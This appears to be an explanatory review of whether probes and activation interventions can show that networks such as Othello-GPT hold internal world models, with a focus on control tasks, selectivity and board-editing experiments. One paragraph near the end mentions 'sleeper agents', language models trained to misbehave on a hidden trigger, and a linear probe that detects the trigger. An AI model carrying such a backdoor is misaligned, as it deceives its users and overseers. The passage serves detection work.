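# Can probing classifiers or causal interventions establish that a neural network has a world model?

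## What a probe is and what the world-model claim says

In research on the inner workings of neural networks, a world model is an internal encoding of the situation behind a network's input. For example, a network that has processed the moves of a chess game has a world model if its internal numbers encode where the pieces now stand. The idea is older than artificial intelligence. Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* recounts that in 1943 the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik suggested that an organism might carry a "small-scale model" of reality in its head and try out possible actions on it.

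Nobody disputes that a system has a world model when engineers deliberately build one in. The dispute is about networks trained only to predict the next item of a sequence, such as the next word of a text or the next move of a game. According to *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022), such a network may have memorised "surface statistics", a long list of correlations between items, or it may track the process that generates the sequences.

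Prominent researchers disagree about whether language models learn world models. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, Melanie Mitchell quotes OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, who holds that a network learns a world model when it learns to predict text well. She contrasts his view with that of Subbarao Kambhampati and Yann LeCun, who attribute much of language models' success to approximate retrieval from a vast memorised store. Others suspect something in between, which Quanta Magazine describes as "bags of heuristics", or many disconnected rules of thumb that work case by case and may contradict one another.

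All these mechanisms can give the same answers on familiar inputs, so good performance there does not show which one a network uses. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) gives the example of a program that predicts tic-tac-toe boards perfectly from a stored table of move sequences. It would be odd to say that program has a model of the game. The difference matters mainly because a table fails on any sequence it does not contain, while a real model of the game should still work on it. Researchers have therefore looked inside the networks, using two main tools.

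### Activations, probes and interventions

A network of this kind first turns each item of the sequence, such as a move in a game, into a vector, which is a list of numbers. Each layer of the network then computes new vectors from those of the layer below and mixes in information from earlier positions. After the last layer, a final step converts the vector at the latest position into a probability for every possible next item. An activation is the vector that the network computes at a given layer and position while it processes an input. In Othello-GPT, which Li and colleagues trained on move lists from the board game Othello, each activation has 512 numbers, and none of them is labeled with what it represents.

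A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a chosen property from a network's activations. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) gives the standard description, in which a network *f* computes an activation *f*ₗ(*x*) at layer *l* from an input *x*, and the probe *g* predicts a property *z* from that activation. Researchers run the network on many inputs for which they know *z*, pair each recorded activation with its value of *z*, train the probe on some of the pairs and test it on the rest. They keep the network's weights frozen, so training the probe cannot change the network.

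For Othello the property might be the state of one square: black, white or empty. A linear probe computes a score for each of the three answers as a weighted sum of the 512 numbers. It then turns the scores into probabilities:

*p* = softmax(*Wx*)

Here *x* is the activation, *W* is a table of learned weights, and softmax turns any list of scores into positive numbers that add up to one. A multilayer probe adds one or two hidden layers between the activation and the output. With one hidden layer, the formula becomes *p* = softmax(*W*₁ ReLU(*W*₂*x*)), where ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The hidden layer lets the probe detect patterns that no single weighted sum can capture, such as a property that holds when exactly one of two numbers is high. It also lets the probe do more of the computation itself, which makes its success harder to attribute to the network.

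In an intervention, researchers change a network's activations during a run and measure how the output changes. The crudest kind is ablation, in which they disable some of the network's units and see what gets worse. Activation patching is more precise. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) explains it with two prompts. Researchers run a language model on "The capital of France is" and store its activations. They then run it on "The capital of Germany is", but replace one component's activations with those stored from the first run. If the answer changes from Berlin to Paris, that component carries information that affects the answer.

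A probe can also steer an intervention, and this is how Li and colleagues edited a board. During training, the activation stays fixed while the probe's weights change until its answer matches the true board. To make an edit, researchers fix the probe instead and change the activation until the probe's answer matches a board of their choosing. Each step follows the rule

*x*′ = *x* − α ∂*L*/∂*x*

where *L* measures the gap between the probe's answer and the desired board, and α sets the size of the step. The network then finishes its computation from the altered activation, and the researchers check which moves it now predicts.

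### Four claims of rising strength

People who write that a network "has a world model" may be making any of four claims. An Othello position small enough to check by hand shows how much these claims differ.

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. Every move must trap at least one enemy disc in a straight line between the new disc and another disc of the mover's colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. The game starts with white discs on d4 and e5 and black discs on d5 and e4. Suppose that Black plays d3, White replies c3 and Black plays c4. The middle of the board now looks like this, with every other square empty:

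| | c | d | e |
|---|---|---|---|
| **3** | white | black | empty |
| **4** | black | black | black |
| **5** | empty | black | white |

It is White's turn, and the only legal moves are c5 and e3. The disc on d4 started white, and each of the three moves so far has flipped it, so it is now black. The network's input consists only of those moves, d3, c3 and c4. It doesn't include the disc's color changes or the name of the square d4.

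The weakest claim is that the world state, here the arrangement of discs, is decodable, meaning that a probe can predict it from activations better than a suitable baseline can. Given the activation after c4, the probe should predict "black" for d4, and it should do as well on games it was not trained on. Doing no better than always guessing the most common answer for that square would be evidence against the claim. It would not prove that the state can't be decoded, because a different kind of probe might succeed.

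A stronger claim is that training made the world state accessible in the activations. The list of moves determines the whole board, so in a sense the input already contains the information, and the question is whether the network has made it easier to extract. A linear probe could learn some facts from the raw moves, such as that square c4 has a disc on it, because "c4" is in the list. Finding the colour of the disc on d4, however, requires tracking the flips. It would count against the claim if an equally simple probe did just as well on the raw moves, or on the activations of a copy of the network with random weights. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, raises the same worry about language. Texts describe places in the same region, and people of the same era, in similar words, so a probe might recover a rough map or timeline from word associations alone, without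 the network's processing of the sentence.

The next claim is that the network uses the world state, meaning that the encoding affects its output. Suppose researchers edit the activation so that d4 becomes white in the encoded board and nothing else changes. Under the rules, White could then also play b4, d2, d6 or f4, so a network that uses the encoded board should raise the probability of those four moves. If the probe's output for d4 changed to "white" but the network still predicted only c5 and e3, the encoding would appear to have no effect on the network's output. A shift towards arbitrary squares would not support the claim either, because almost any damage to the activations can disturb the output.

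The strongest claim is that the network keeps one consistent state and updates it by the right rules, even in unfamiliar situations. If Black had opened with c4, White had replied c3 and Black had then played d3, the board would be the same. A network with a single consistent state should therefore treat the two games alike from then on. It would count against the claim if the network treated b4 as legal after only one of the two move orders, or if it broke the rules only in unusual games. A network that used separate local rules, several of which depended on the encoded colour of d4, could respond correctly to the edit in the previous paragraph and still fail these tests.

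The claims are ordered more by how ambitious they are than by strict logic. For example, a network can use a fact that was already explicit in its input, such as whether c4 is occupied.

### What different authors mean by a world model

The term "world model" has no agreed definition, as both Mitchell and the theoretical paper *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) point out. It has a separate meaning in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by acting. The survey *World Models* (2026) defines it as an internal predictive model of how an environment evolves and how the agent's actions affect that evolution. Engineers usually build such a model as a separate component, so nobody has to search for it. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg add that a network built to make these predictions need not contain a world model in the sense that concerns people who study activations.

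Jacob Andreas of MIT has proposed a scale for world models, which Mitchell explains with the solar system. The lowest level is a look-up table of stored answers. The next is a map, which shows where the planets are, followed by an orrery, whose moving parts show where they will be. The highest is a simulator, which can also work out what would happen if the Sun were heavier. A decodable Othello board is a map on this scale, but the claim of consistent updating requires at least an orrery.

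Li and colleagues define world models as "understandable models of the process producing the sequences". Although the definition mentions a process, what they look for in the network is a state, the current board. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg later made this approach precise. Let *w* be a state of the world, α the process that turns it into input for the network, and *f*₁ the part of the network up to the chosen layer. The layer contains a world model if there are two suitably simple functions, a probe *g* and a description φ of the world, such that

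*g*(*f*₁(α(*w*))) = φ(*w*)

The probe recovers from the activation what an observer would learn by looking at the world directly. *g* must be a simple function, because without that limit almost anything would qualify.

They then add conditions to exclude trivial cases. The model counts as learned only if no comparably simple function can extract it from the raw input. It counts as emergent only if no simple function can extract it from the output, which excludes a network that encodes the mood of a review because its task is to report that mood. It is causal if its value predicts at least some aspect of what the network does. These conditions cover decodability, learning and use fairly closely, but mostly not consistent updating, because the three authors leave the effects of actions to future work. They also accept approximate matches, and acknowledge that a network may meet their definition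 while relying partly on unrelated heuristics.

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, set a much stricter standard that doesn't involve activations. They say a network "recovers" the world only if it can generate every valid sequence and no invalid ones. The network must therefore allow the same continuations after any two sequences that lead to the same state. If two sequences lead to different states, it must allow some continuation, possibly a long one, after one but not the other.

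They show why checking single moves is a poor test with a variant of Connect-4 in which players drop discs into seven columns until the whole grid is full. A program that picks a column at random, without seeing the board, always makes a legal move when no column is full. On a grid a thousand rows high, no column is full in more than 99 percent of states. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, also measure a network against the true rules but settle for soundness, meaning that the network never produces an invalid continuation of a valid sequence. They do so because a classic result in learning theory shows that no learner can be sure of recovering the complete rules from examples alone, even for quite simple formal languages.

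The same system can meet one of these standards and fail another. The tic-tac-toe table would pass a test of outputs, but Li, Viégas and Wattenberg would say it has no world model. A network with a decodable board representation that steers most of its moves would satisfy them, but it would fail the test of Vafa and colleagues if it made even a handful of illegal moves.

Philosophers approach the question through the concept of representation. Machine-learning researchers often call any activation a "representation", which makes it trivial that networks have representations. In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding proposes three criteria for a sense of the word that can explain behaviour. The activations must bear information about a property, the system must use that information to perform its task, and it must be possible for an activation to misrepresent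 the property. A successful probe shows that the first criterion is met. To test the second, Harding proposes removing the information, leaving the activation otherwise unchanged, and checking whether performance drops.

Millière and Buckner adopt the same criteria and stress that a probe shows little by itself. If someone threw block letters spelling a word into a pond, an observer with good enough equipment might recover the word from the ripples, but no one would conclude that the pond represents the word.

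The criterion of misrepresentation is meant to explain mistakes. If a network encoded d4 as white in the position above and therefore proposed the illegal move b4, the wrong encoding would explain the move. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, thinks this criterion is too strict. A person who holds a map of Toronto the wrong way round will get lost quite reliably, but the fault lies in how they read the map. Yetman instead requires that the information enable robust behaviour related to the property, meaning behaviour that survives small changes in the circumstances, and that the internal state help cause that behaviour.

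The strict view requires full agreement with the true rules, but neither philosopher does. Vafa and colleagues treat an illegal move as evidence that the network has failed to recover the world. On Harding's account, the same move might be the best evidence that the network represents the board, if the encoded board was wrong in exactly the way that would make the move legal.

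## What probes can show and which controls they need

A probe is a trained classifier, so when it gives the right answer, either the network or the probe may have computed that answer. Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that if an activation preserves everything in the input, a strong enough probe with enough training data can learn any function of that input.

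Researchers could mistake a board computed by their probe for one computed by the network. Suppose that after the Othello moves d3, c3 and c4, a network stored only those three moves. The moves determine the board, so a probe with enough hidden layers could learn the flipping rule from the probe's training games, replay the moves and output "black" for d4.

### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang's remedy is to train the same kind of probe on a second task with arbitrary answers and measure how well it does. Their main example is part-of-speech tagging, in which the probe labels each word of a sentence as a noun, a verb and so on. They distinguish word types, which are entries in the vocabulary, from tokens, which are individual occurrences of those entries in a text.

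Take a vocabulary of five types: "the", "a", "dogs", "long" and "run". To build a control task, researchers draw one tag at random for each type and give that tag to every token of the type, in the training and test sentences alike. Suppose they draw "noun" for "the" and "long", "verb" for "a" and "dogs", and "determiner" for "run". The phrases "the dogs run" and "a long run" then have these labels:

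| Word | the | dogs | run | a | long | run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Real tag** | determiner | noun | verb | determiner | adjective | noun |
| **Control label** | noun | verb | determiner | verb | noun | determiner |

The real part-of-speech tag of "run" depends on the words around it, but its control label, "determiner", is the same in every sentence. That label has no connection to how "run" is used in English, so a probe can get it right only by recognising the word from its activation and remembering its label from training. This doesn't work for words that weren't in the training data. Apart from lucky guesses, the probe's accuracy on the control task therefore can't exceed the share of test tokens whose word types occurred in training.

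Selectivity is the gap between the two scores:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Hewitt and Liang measured it on ELMo, a language model from 2018 that processes each sentence in both directions. They trained their probes on the activations of its first layer for about 40,000 hand-annotated sentences with 45 different tags. They also tested dependency edges, where the probe must find the word on which each word grammatically depends. The control task there gave each word type one of three arbitrary rules: attach to itself, to the first word or to the last word. For this task a bilinear probe, which scores pairs of words by weighted products of their activations, took the place of the linear one. With 1,000 units in each hidden layer, the results in percent were:

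| Probe | Part of speech: real | Control | Selectivity | Dependency edges: real | Control | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear or bilinear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| Two hidden layers | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |

On the real tagging task, the probes were almost equally accurate. But the probe with one hidden layer also learned arbitrary labels for almost 93 percent of tokens, so its 97.3 percent accuracy on the real task is weak evidence about ELMo. Even the linear probe memorised many of the arbitrary labels. On dependency edges, the multilayer probes were clearly more accurate than the bilinear one, and Hewitt and Liang accept that a bilinear function may be unable to extract some of ELMo's information about sentence structure. Low selectivity leaves the source of a probe's success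 unclear, but it doesn't show that the information is missing.

Dropout, which switches off random units during training, was then the most popular way to restrain a probe. In part-of-speech tagging, however, 40 percent dropout lowered selectivity from 4.5 to 4.1 for the probe with one hidden layer and from 4.2 to 3.4 for the probe with two. Shrinking the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 worked much better. The selectivity of the probe with one hidden layer rose to 16.6, and its tagging accuracy fell by only a tenth of a point.

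Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. A linear probe tagged parts of speech slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second (97.2 against 96.6 percent), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that individual words are easier to identify in the first layer, which lets the probe tag a word by its identity, since most words nearly always have the same part of speech.

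### Should the probe be weak or strong?

Control tasks favour weak probes. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue for the opposite. They take the purpose of probing to be an estimate of mutual information, the amount by which knowing the activation *R* reduces uncertainty about the property *T*:

*I*(*T*; *R*) = *H*(*T*) − *H*(*T* | *R*)

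*H*(*T*) is the uncertainty about *T* before seeing the activation *R*, and *H*(*T* | *R*) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Nobody can calculate the second term directly, but a probe's average prediction loss is never lower than it. Each probe therefore gives a lower bound on the information the activation carries about *T*, and a better probe gives a higher bound. On this view, researchers should always use the strongest probe they can train, and asking whether the activation encodes the structure or the probe has learned the task poses a "false dichotomy".

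Hewitt and Liang noticed that their multilayer probe often tagged names ending in "s" as plural, such as "Systems" in a company's name. They suspected that the probe was combining separate signals for names and plurals in a way that ELMo did not. Pimentel and colleagues reply that the stronger probe made fewer errors overall, so it is less likely to mislead. They also see no reason to penalise memorisation, because it is part of knowing a language.

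Pimentel and colleagues prove within their framework that if no two sentences produce the same activations, the activations hold exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does, because one can in principle recover the sentence from them. By the same reasoning, Othello activations that preserve the list of moves contain all the information about the board. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers should study how easily a probe can extract a property, and they leave it to others to define ease of extraction.

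Experiments by Pimentel and colleagues also show that a real probe can fall short of the ideal one. They compared the language model BERT with fastText, which gives each word a fixed vector regardless of context. In theory, BERT's activations must contain at least as much information about parts of speech as fastText's vectors, because they also identify the word. Yet the estimate of this information was higher for BERT in only five of eleven languages. Pimentel and colleagues attribute this to limited training data, which kept even their strongest probes from extracting all the information.

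*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) proposes a way to measure how easily a probe can extract labels from activations. Alice has the activations and their labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If both have a probe that gives the correct label a probability of *p*, sending that label takes −log₂ *p* bits, so a probability of one half takes one bit and one eighth takes three. But Bob doesn't start with a trained probe, so the total must also include the bits it takes for him to get one.

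In their "online" version, Alice sends a small first block of labels without any probe. Both sides train identical probes on that block and use them to encode the next one, then retrain on everything sent so far, and so on. The total length is

*L* = *t*₁ log₂ *K* − Σᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ(labels in the next block | their activations)

where *t*₁ is the number of labels in the first block, *K* is the number of possible labels, and *p*ᵢ is the probe trained on the first *i* blocks. A probe that learns the task from a few examples produces a short code. A second version charges for the probe's weights directly and removes units that don't earn their cost.

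Voita and Titov repeated the tagging experiment with a large probe that had two hidden layers. On ELMo's first layer, it scored 97.5 percent on the real task and 91.9 percent on the control task, but the second version of the code needed 85 kilobits for the real labels and 470 for the arbitrary ones. What remained of the probe had hidden layers of 55 and 35 units for the real task, against 272 and 260 for the control. On the word vectors that feed ELMo's first layer, accuracy was higher on the control task than on the real one (96.3 against 93.7 percent), yet the control task still needed a longer code (267 against 163 kilobits). On all seven language tasks they tried, the first layer of the trained ELMo also gave shorter codes than the same layer with random weights.

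For a board game, researchers can test whether a strong probe picks out a board the network has encoded or works out the board itself. They can measure how many example games the probe needs for training. It should need far fewer to pick out an encoded board than to learn the rule for flipping pieces.

Both approaches still assume that accuracy on the control task comes from the probe alone. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) tested that assumption on the language model GPT-2 in *Probing via Prompting*. They assigned every word type a random part of speech, then trained probes on the normal model and on a copy with random weights. If the probe alone memorised the assignments, its accuracy should have been about the same on both. On the random copy, it fell from 69.6 to 45.7 percent for a multilayer probe and from 48.8 to 35.8 percent for a linear one.

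They also trained a prefix of 200 vectors that makes GPT-2 itself output the label, without a separate classifier. Its control accuracy fell from 74.5 to 7.7 percent. This method was the worst of the three by selectivity but the best by the other common test, because it learned almost nothing from the random network on the real task.

In Hewitt and Liang's experiments, a linear probe did somewhat better on the control task with an untrained network than with ELMo's first layer. The untrained network received ELMo's trained word vectors as input, so its activations probably still made words easy to tell apart. Control accuracy depends on how clearly the activations identify each word as well as on the strength of the probe. Two networks can therefore differ in selectivity even if they encode the property equally well.

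### Controls for properties that depend on the whole input

The original control task suits properties of single words. Belinkov notes that it is less clear how to extend it to properties of whole sentences. The state of a game board poses the same difficulty because it depends on all the moves so far. Researchers have responded by designing controls to test for the shortcut that concerns them most.

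Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, studied the language models LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on 25 reasoning tasks. They let each model write out its reasoning and saved the activations at every step. They then patched each saved activation into a second run in which the model had to answer immediately, and recorded whether the answer was correct. A linear probe predicted this outcome from the saved activation alone, with an average score of 0.836 for LLaMA and 0.796 for Qwen, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

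Activations from early in the reasoning lead to the right answer more often than later ones, so a probe could do fairly well just by detecting position. Mehrafarin and Konstas therefore assigned their control labels by position instead of by word. In one control, they gave all activations at the same position the same random label. The probes on the real labels beat this control by an average of 0.221 for LLaMA and 0.197 for Qwen. In the other control, they shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position, which kept each position's success rate but removed any other link between activations and labels. All 50 probes beat this control, by an average of 0.284 for LLaMA and 0.263 for Qwen, so position explains only a small part of what these probes detect.

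A control can also overturn a result. In *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), probes with hidden layers appeared to find an object's colour in all six language models tested. The correct answer was among the probes' top ten predictions at least 82 percent of the time. Probes trained on control labels did as well or better, so the paper counts all six results as failures.

A control can be too easy or too hard to beat. *Tokenization and Architecture Jointly Allocate Component Roles in Time Series Transformers* (2026) describes an easy one, which gives every token its own random label. No probe can predict such labels on new data, so the control score stays at chance however strong the probe is. Selectivity, which is accuracy minus the control score, then adds no information beyond accuracy. Across the first layer of one network, the two rose by 26.70 and 26.71 points. *Geometrically Disentangling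 Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) reports a control that was too hard, which gives each word a fixed label. It was tested against two properties that depend mostly on context, including the distance between a word and the word it depends on. The fixed labels were easier to decode than the true answers, so selectivity was negative throughout the language model's training.

*Refit the Probe* (2026) comes closest to the board-game case. Its networks track a changing state, such as whether a count is odd or even, and its control swaps whole histories of labels between sequences. On the odd-or-even task, the control probes stayed at the 50 percent baseline, while the real probes scored almost 100 percent. This shows that the real probes did not rely on position or label frequency. The control can't rule out that a probe tracks the state by itself, because the swapped labels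 no longer follow from the sequence, so even a probe that could track the state would fail the control.

For an Othello board, probes trained on the raw moves and on a network with random weights are still the more informative baselines. *Before the Choice* (2026) treats such baselines as part of what the claim means.

### Information that the network does not need

Even if a probe passes every control and the property is easy to extract, the network may not use it. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested this in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* by training networks on data in which the property could not help with the task.

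Their networks learned natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence implies a second, contradicts it or does neither. The researchers built a control dataset by selecting about 70,000 pairs from a large collection, all with the main verb of both sentences in the past tense. Because tense never varied, encoding it did not help a network trained on these pairs do the task. They trained one network on this dataset and, for comparison, another on an equally large random sample of all pairs. They then froze both networks and trained probes to tell past from present tense in other sentences, where guessing would score 50 percent.

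For an encoder that averages the vectors of a two-way recurrent network, the tense probe scored 82.79 percent when tense had never varied in training and 82.93 percent when it had. Probes for whether the subject or object was singular or plural gave similarly close scores. The tense probe can't have relied on memorised verbs, because the words that reveal the tense in the test sentences did not appear in its training data.

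One explanation is that the information about tense came from the word vectors, which had been pretrained on a huge amount of text. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment with random word vectors that the networks had to train themselves. Accuracy dropped sharply, to 63.07 percent with constant tense and 63.75 percent with varying tense, so most of the information about tense had evidently come from the pretrained vectors. But accuracy was still above chance, and it was almost the same whether or not tense could have helped with the task.

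Some present-tense sentences probably slipped into the control dataset, because the automatic labels for tense agreed with the standard ones only about 89 percent of the time. An artificial task avoided this problem. The network was given two strings of the letters a and b and had to classify whether both began with the same letter. Half of the strings also contained a c at a random place after the first letter, where it had no bearing on the answer. A probe could still detect the c well above chance. Networks with fewer units retained less of this useless information, which suggests that a network with spare capacity may keep details of its input that the task doesn't require.

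These experiments used recurrent networks and simple sums of word vectors. Ravichander and colleagues left transformers, the design behind today's language models, to later work. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) similarly found that the right answer could be decoded from a language model even when it did not determine the output. On trials where the model chose the wrong answer, a linear probe trained on its last layer recovered the correct one 73.9 percent of the time, 37 times the rate expected by chance.

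Encoding the board would help a network predict legal Othello moves, whereas encoding tense would not help a network whose inputs are all in the past tense. But a probe alone cannot show whether the Othello network uses the board information it encodes.

### What probes remain good for

Belinkov's review groups the problems of probing into five concerns, including the need for controls and the choice of classifier. Belinkov argues that researchers need an upper limit as well as a baseline, because an accuracy of 87.8 percent means little until they know how well people or a model trained for that one task can do. The review also recommends reporting a probe's complexity along with its accuracy.

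Probing evidence is also only correlational. Researchers train the probe after the network, so its success doesn't show that the network uses the information the probe finds. Early tests of whether networks use such information had mixed results. In a 2018 experiment, using a probe to adjust a language model's activations improved its grammar on test sentences. A later method, amnesic probing, erased properties that probes had found easily, often with little harm to the model's predictions.

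Belinkov also warns against confusing datasets with tasks. A result holds for a network trained on one dataset and a probe trained on another, and few studies have varied either. Finally, researchers must choose in advance which property to look for. They can look for a board only if they have thought of it and have labels for it, and a network might represent the game in terms that nobody has tried.

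Belinkov thinks that, within these limits, probes can support relative claims, such as that a property is easier to extract from one layer than from another. Engineers can also use probes to find out what information is available in activations they plan to reuse. Later surveys give a similar assessment. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) recommend using probes mainly to generate hypotheses, which researchers should then test by intervening on the network.

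When the only aim is detection, a probe can be useful even if nobody knows whether the model uses the signal it detects. Barez and colleagues give the example of "sleeper agents", language models that researchers had trained to misbehave when a hidden trigger appeared. A simple linear probe separated triggered from ordinary inputs almost perfectly, so it works as an alarm.

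## What happened when researchers edited the board inside a network

Researchers first edited activations to test whether language models use what probes find about grammar. Experiments on board games came a few years later.

### Two early tests on grammar

In *Under the Hood* (2018), Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues studied how a recurrent language model makes verbs agree with their subjects. In "An official estimate issued in 2003 suggests", the verb must be singular because "estimate" is. The model sometimes chose the wrong form. Probes suggested that in those sentences it had encoded the subject's number badly when it read the subject.

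The researchers therefore paused the model just after the subject, used a probe to move its activations a small step towards the correct grammatical number, and then let it process the rest of the sentence. Before the edit, the model gave "suggest" a slightly higher probability than "suggests" in the example sentence. Afterwards, "suggests" was clearly more probable. Accuracy rose from 78.1 to 85.4 percent on ordinary sentences and from 70.7 to 75.6 percent on nonsense sentences with the same grammar. The ordinary set had only 41 sentences, so the gain there is about three sentences. The 369 nonsense sentences are better evidence, with about 18 more correct. The researchers supplied the correct number themselves, so the important result is that the edit affected the model's choice of verb several words later.

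Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed properties instead of correcting them. They worked with BERT, which predicts words from the text on both sides. They trained a linear probe for a property, deleted from the activations the directions that the probe relied on, and trained a new probe on what was left. They repeated this until no linear probe did noticeably better than guessing the most common answer. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions. BERT's word predictions were about 94 percent accurate before any removal, and these are the results in percent:

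| Property | Probe accuracy | Word prediction without the property | Word prediction without random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Removing the two phrase boundaries did not hurt word prediction, although probes could find them easily. Removing the other four properties did hurt it, but the result for grammatical role is hard to interpret because erasing it took 738 directions, and deleting that many at random did almost as much damage. Across the six properties, probe accuracy did not correlate significantly with importance for word prediction.

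These edits removed information from BERT's last layer, and Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers. They also found that later layers can restore what an edit removes. When they erased coarse part-of-speech information from one of the first seven layers, probes on later layers lost only about 6 to 13 points of accuracy. Researchers ran into the same problem when they edited Othello networks.

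### Othello-GPT

Li and colleagues trained Othello-GPT on 20 million games in which both sides played random legal moves. The network has eight layers and a vocabulary of 60 items, one for each square on which a player can place a disc. It started with random weights and received no information about which squares are neighbours. On games it had not seen, its top prediction was illegal 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93.29 percent for the untrained network. A second version, trained on about 110,000 games between human experts, made illegal predictions 5.17 percent of the time.

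Othello has far too many possible games for the network to memorise, but Li and colleagues also tested for memorisation directly. They chose one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy of the network without any games that began with it, which removed a quarter of all possible games. This copy's error rate on ordinary test games was still only 0.02 percent.

They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Always answering "empty" would be wrong about 47 percent of the time. Linear probes were wrong on at least 20.4 percent of squares, not much better than the roughly 27 percent they got wrong on a network with random weights. Probes with a hidden layer were wrong on only 1.7 percent at the network's seventh layer. The same kind of probe was wrong 26.2 percent of the time on the random network, so the probe could not work out the board from just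 any activations that preserve some of the moves.

Li and colleagues changed one square at a time, using gradient descent to alter the activation at the latest move until the probe classified the square as being in its new state. A single edit was not enough, because the next layer also draws on the activations at earlier moves, which still encode the old board. In one example, they flipped a disc at the fifth layer and the sixth layer flipped it back. They therefore repeated the edit after every layer from the fourth to the last, and the change held after a few repetitions. Starting earlier would have disturbed layers that did not yet encode the board reliably. Starting much later left the network too little computation to turn the new board into new moves.

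To score an edit, the researchers counted the legal moves on the edited board and took that many of the network's top predictions. Each illegal move on that list and each legal move missing from it counted as an error. In the position after d3, c3 and c4, making d4 white gives White six legal moves. If the network's top six predictions were five of those moves and one illegal move, the score would be two errors.

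| Edited board | Errors per case without the edit | Errors per case with the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable in legal play | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Unreachable in legal play | 2.59 | 0.06 |

Each row covers 1,000 cases. Every wrong move on the list takes the place of a right one, so a case with any errors has at least two. An average of 0.12 errors per case therefore means the network got every move right in at least 940 of the 1,000 reachable cases.

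The unreachable boards are the harder test. Editing in a reachable board might push the activation towards one the network computes in some real game, and the network might have learned which moves follow in games like that. No game leads to an unreachable board, so the network can't have learned that board's legal moves from examples. It must combine the states of the squares in a way that also works for arrangements absent from its training data.

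Li and colleagues trained the probe only on board labels. If they had trained it on the network's predicted moves, gradient descent could have found a change that produced whatever moves they wanted, whether or not the network represented a board. But the probe had not learned which moves are legal, so when the predictions changed to fit the edited board, the connection between board and moves had to come from the network. That connection could still consist of many separate local rules.

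Li and colleagues also used edits to find which squares affect the prediction of a given move. They flipped the encoded disc on each square in turn and recorded the change in the move's probability. In the network trained on random games, the squares with large effects were almost always those that made the move legal. In the network trained on expert games, many other squares mattered too, as one would expect if it had learned something about strategy. This method can miss squares that help make a move legal. If a move traps discs along two lines, breaking one leaves the move legal, so neither line may appear to matter.

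### Mine and yours instead of black and white

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) showed in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* that linear probes can recover the board from Othello-GPT when they classify discs by whether they belong to the player about to move. Li and colleagues had classified discs as black or white, and concluded from their linear probes' poor results that the network's encoding of the board was essentially nonlinear. Othello-GPT predicts moves for both sides under the same rules, so it can do this from which discs belong to the player about to move, without representing their colour.

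Nanda and colleagues relabelled the squares as "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the point of view of the player whose turn it was. On the same network, linear probes for black and white had never exceeded about 75 percent accuracy. With the new labels, they reached 99.6 percent.

A disc is black if either it belongs to the player about to move or White is about to move, but not both. Only a probe with a hidden layer can detect such a pattern, so the nonlinear probes were probably doing part of the computation, although they had found real information about the board. The failure of linear probes trained on black and white labels had wrongly suggested that the network stores the board nonlinearly.

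The new labels also made editing simpler. A linear probe's weights for one answer form a direction, and pushing the activation that way raises the answer's score. To turn an opponent's disc into one of the mover's own, Nanda and colleagues added the "mine" direction at every layer:

*x*′ = *x* + α*p*

Here *p* is the direction and α sets the size of the push. This edit produced 0.10 errors per case, compared with 0.12 for gradient descent and 2.72 with no edit. Adding the "empty" direction erased a disc with 0.02 errors, compared with 0.11 for gradient descent. The success of such simple edits is good evidence that the network itself uses these directions, because one addition is far less likely than repeated gradient steps to find an unnatural change that happens to work.

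They also found a direction for discs that the latest move had flipped. Subtracting it reduced the errors from 1.69 to 0.49, so the direction also affects the predictions, but this edit worked less well than changing the square's owner.

### When the moves don't depend on the whole board

If the network always computed the board first and then used it to find the legal moves, the full board should appear in an earlier layer than the moves. Nanda and colleagues tested this by comparing the first layer at which their probe got all 64 squares right with the first layer at which the network's final output step would already give all the legal moves. From about the 30th move of the game, the legal moves sometimes appeared in an earlier layer than the full board, and this became more common towards the end. It still happened when the probe had to get only 90 percent of the squares right, or only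 the squares that made the moves legal.

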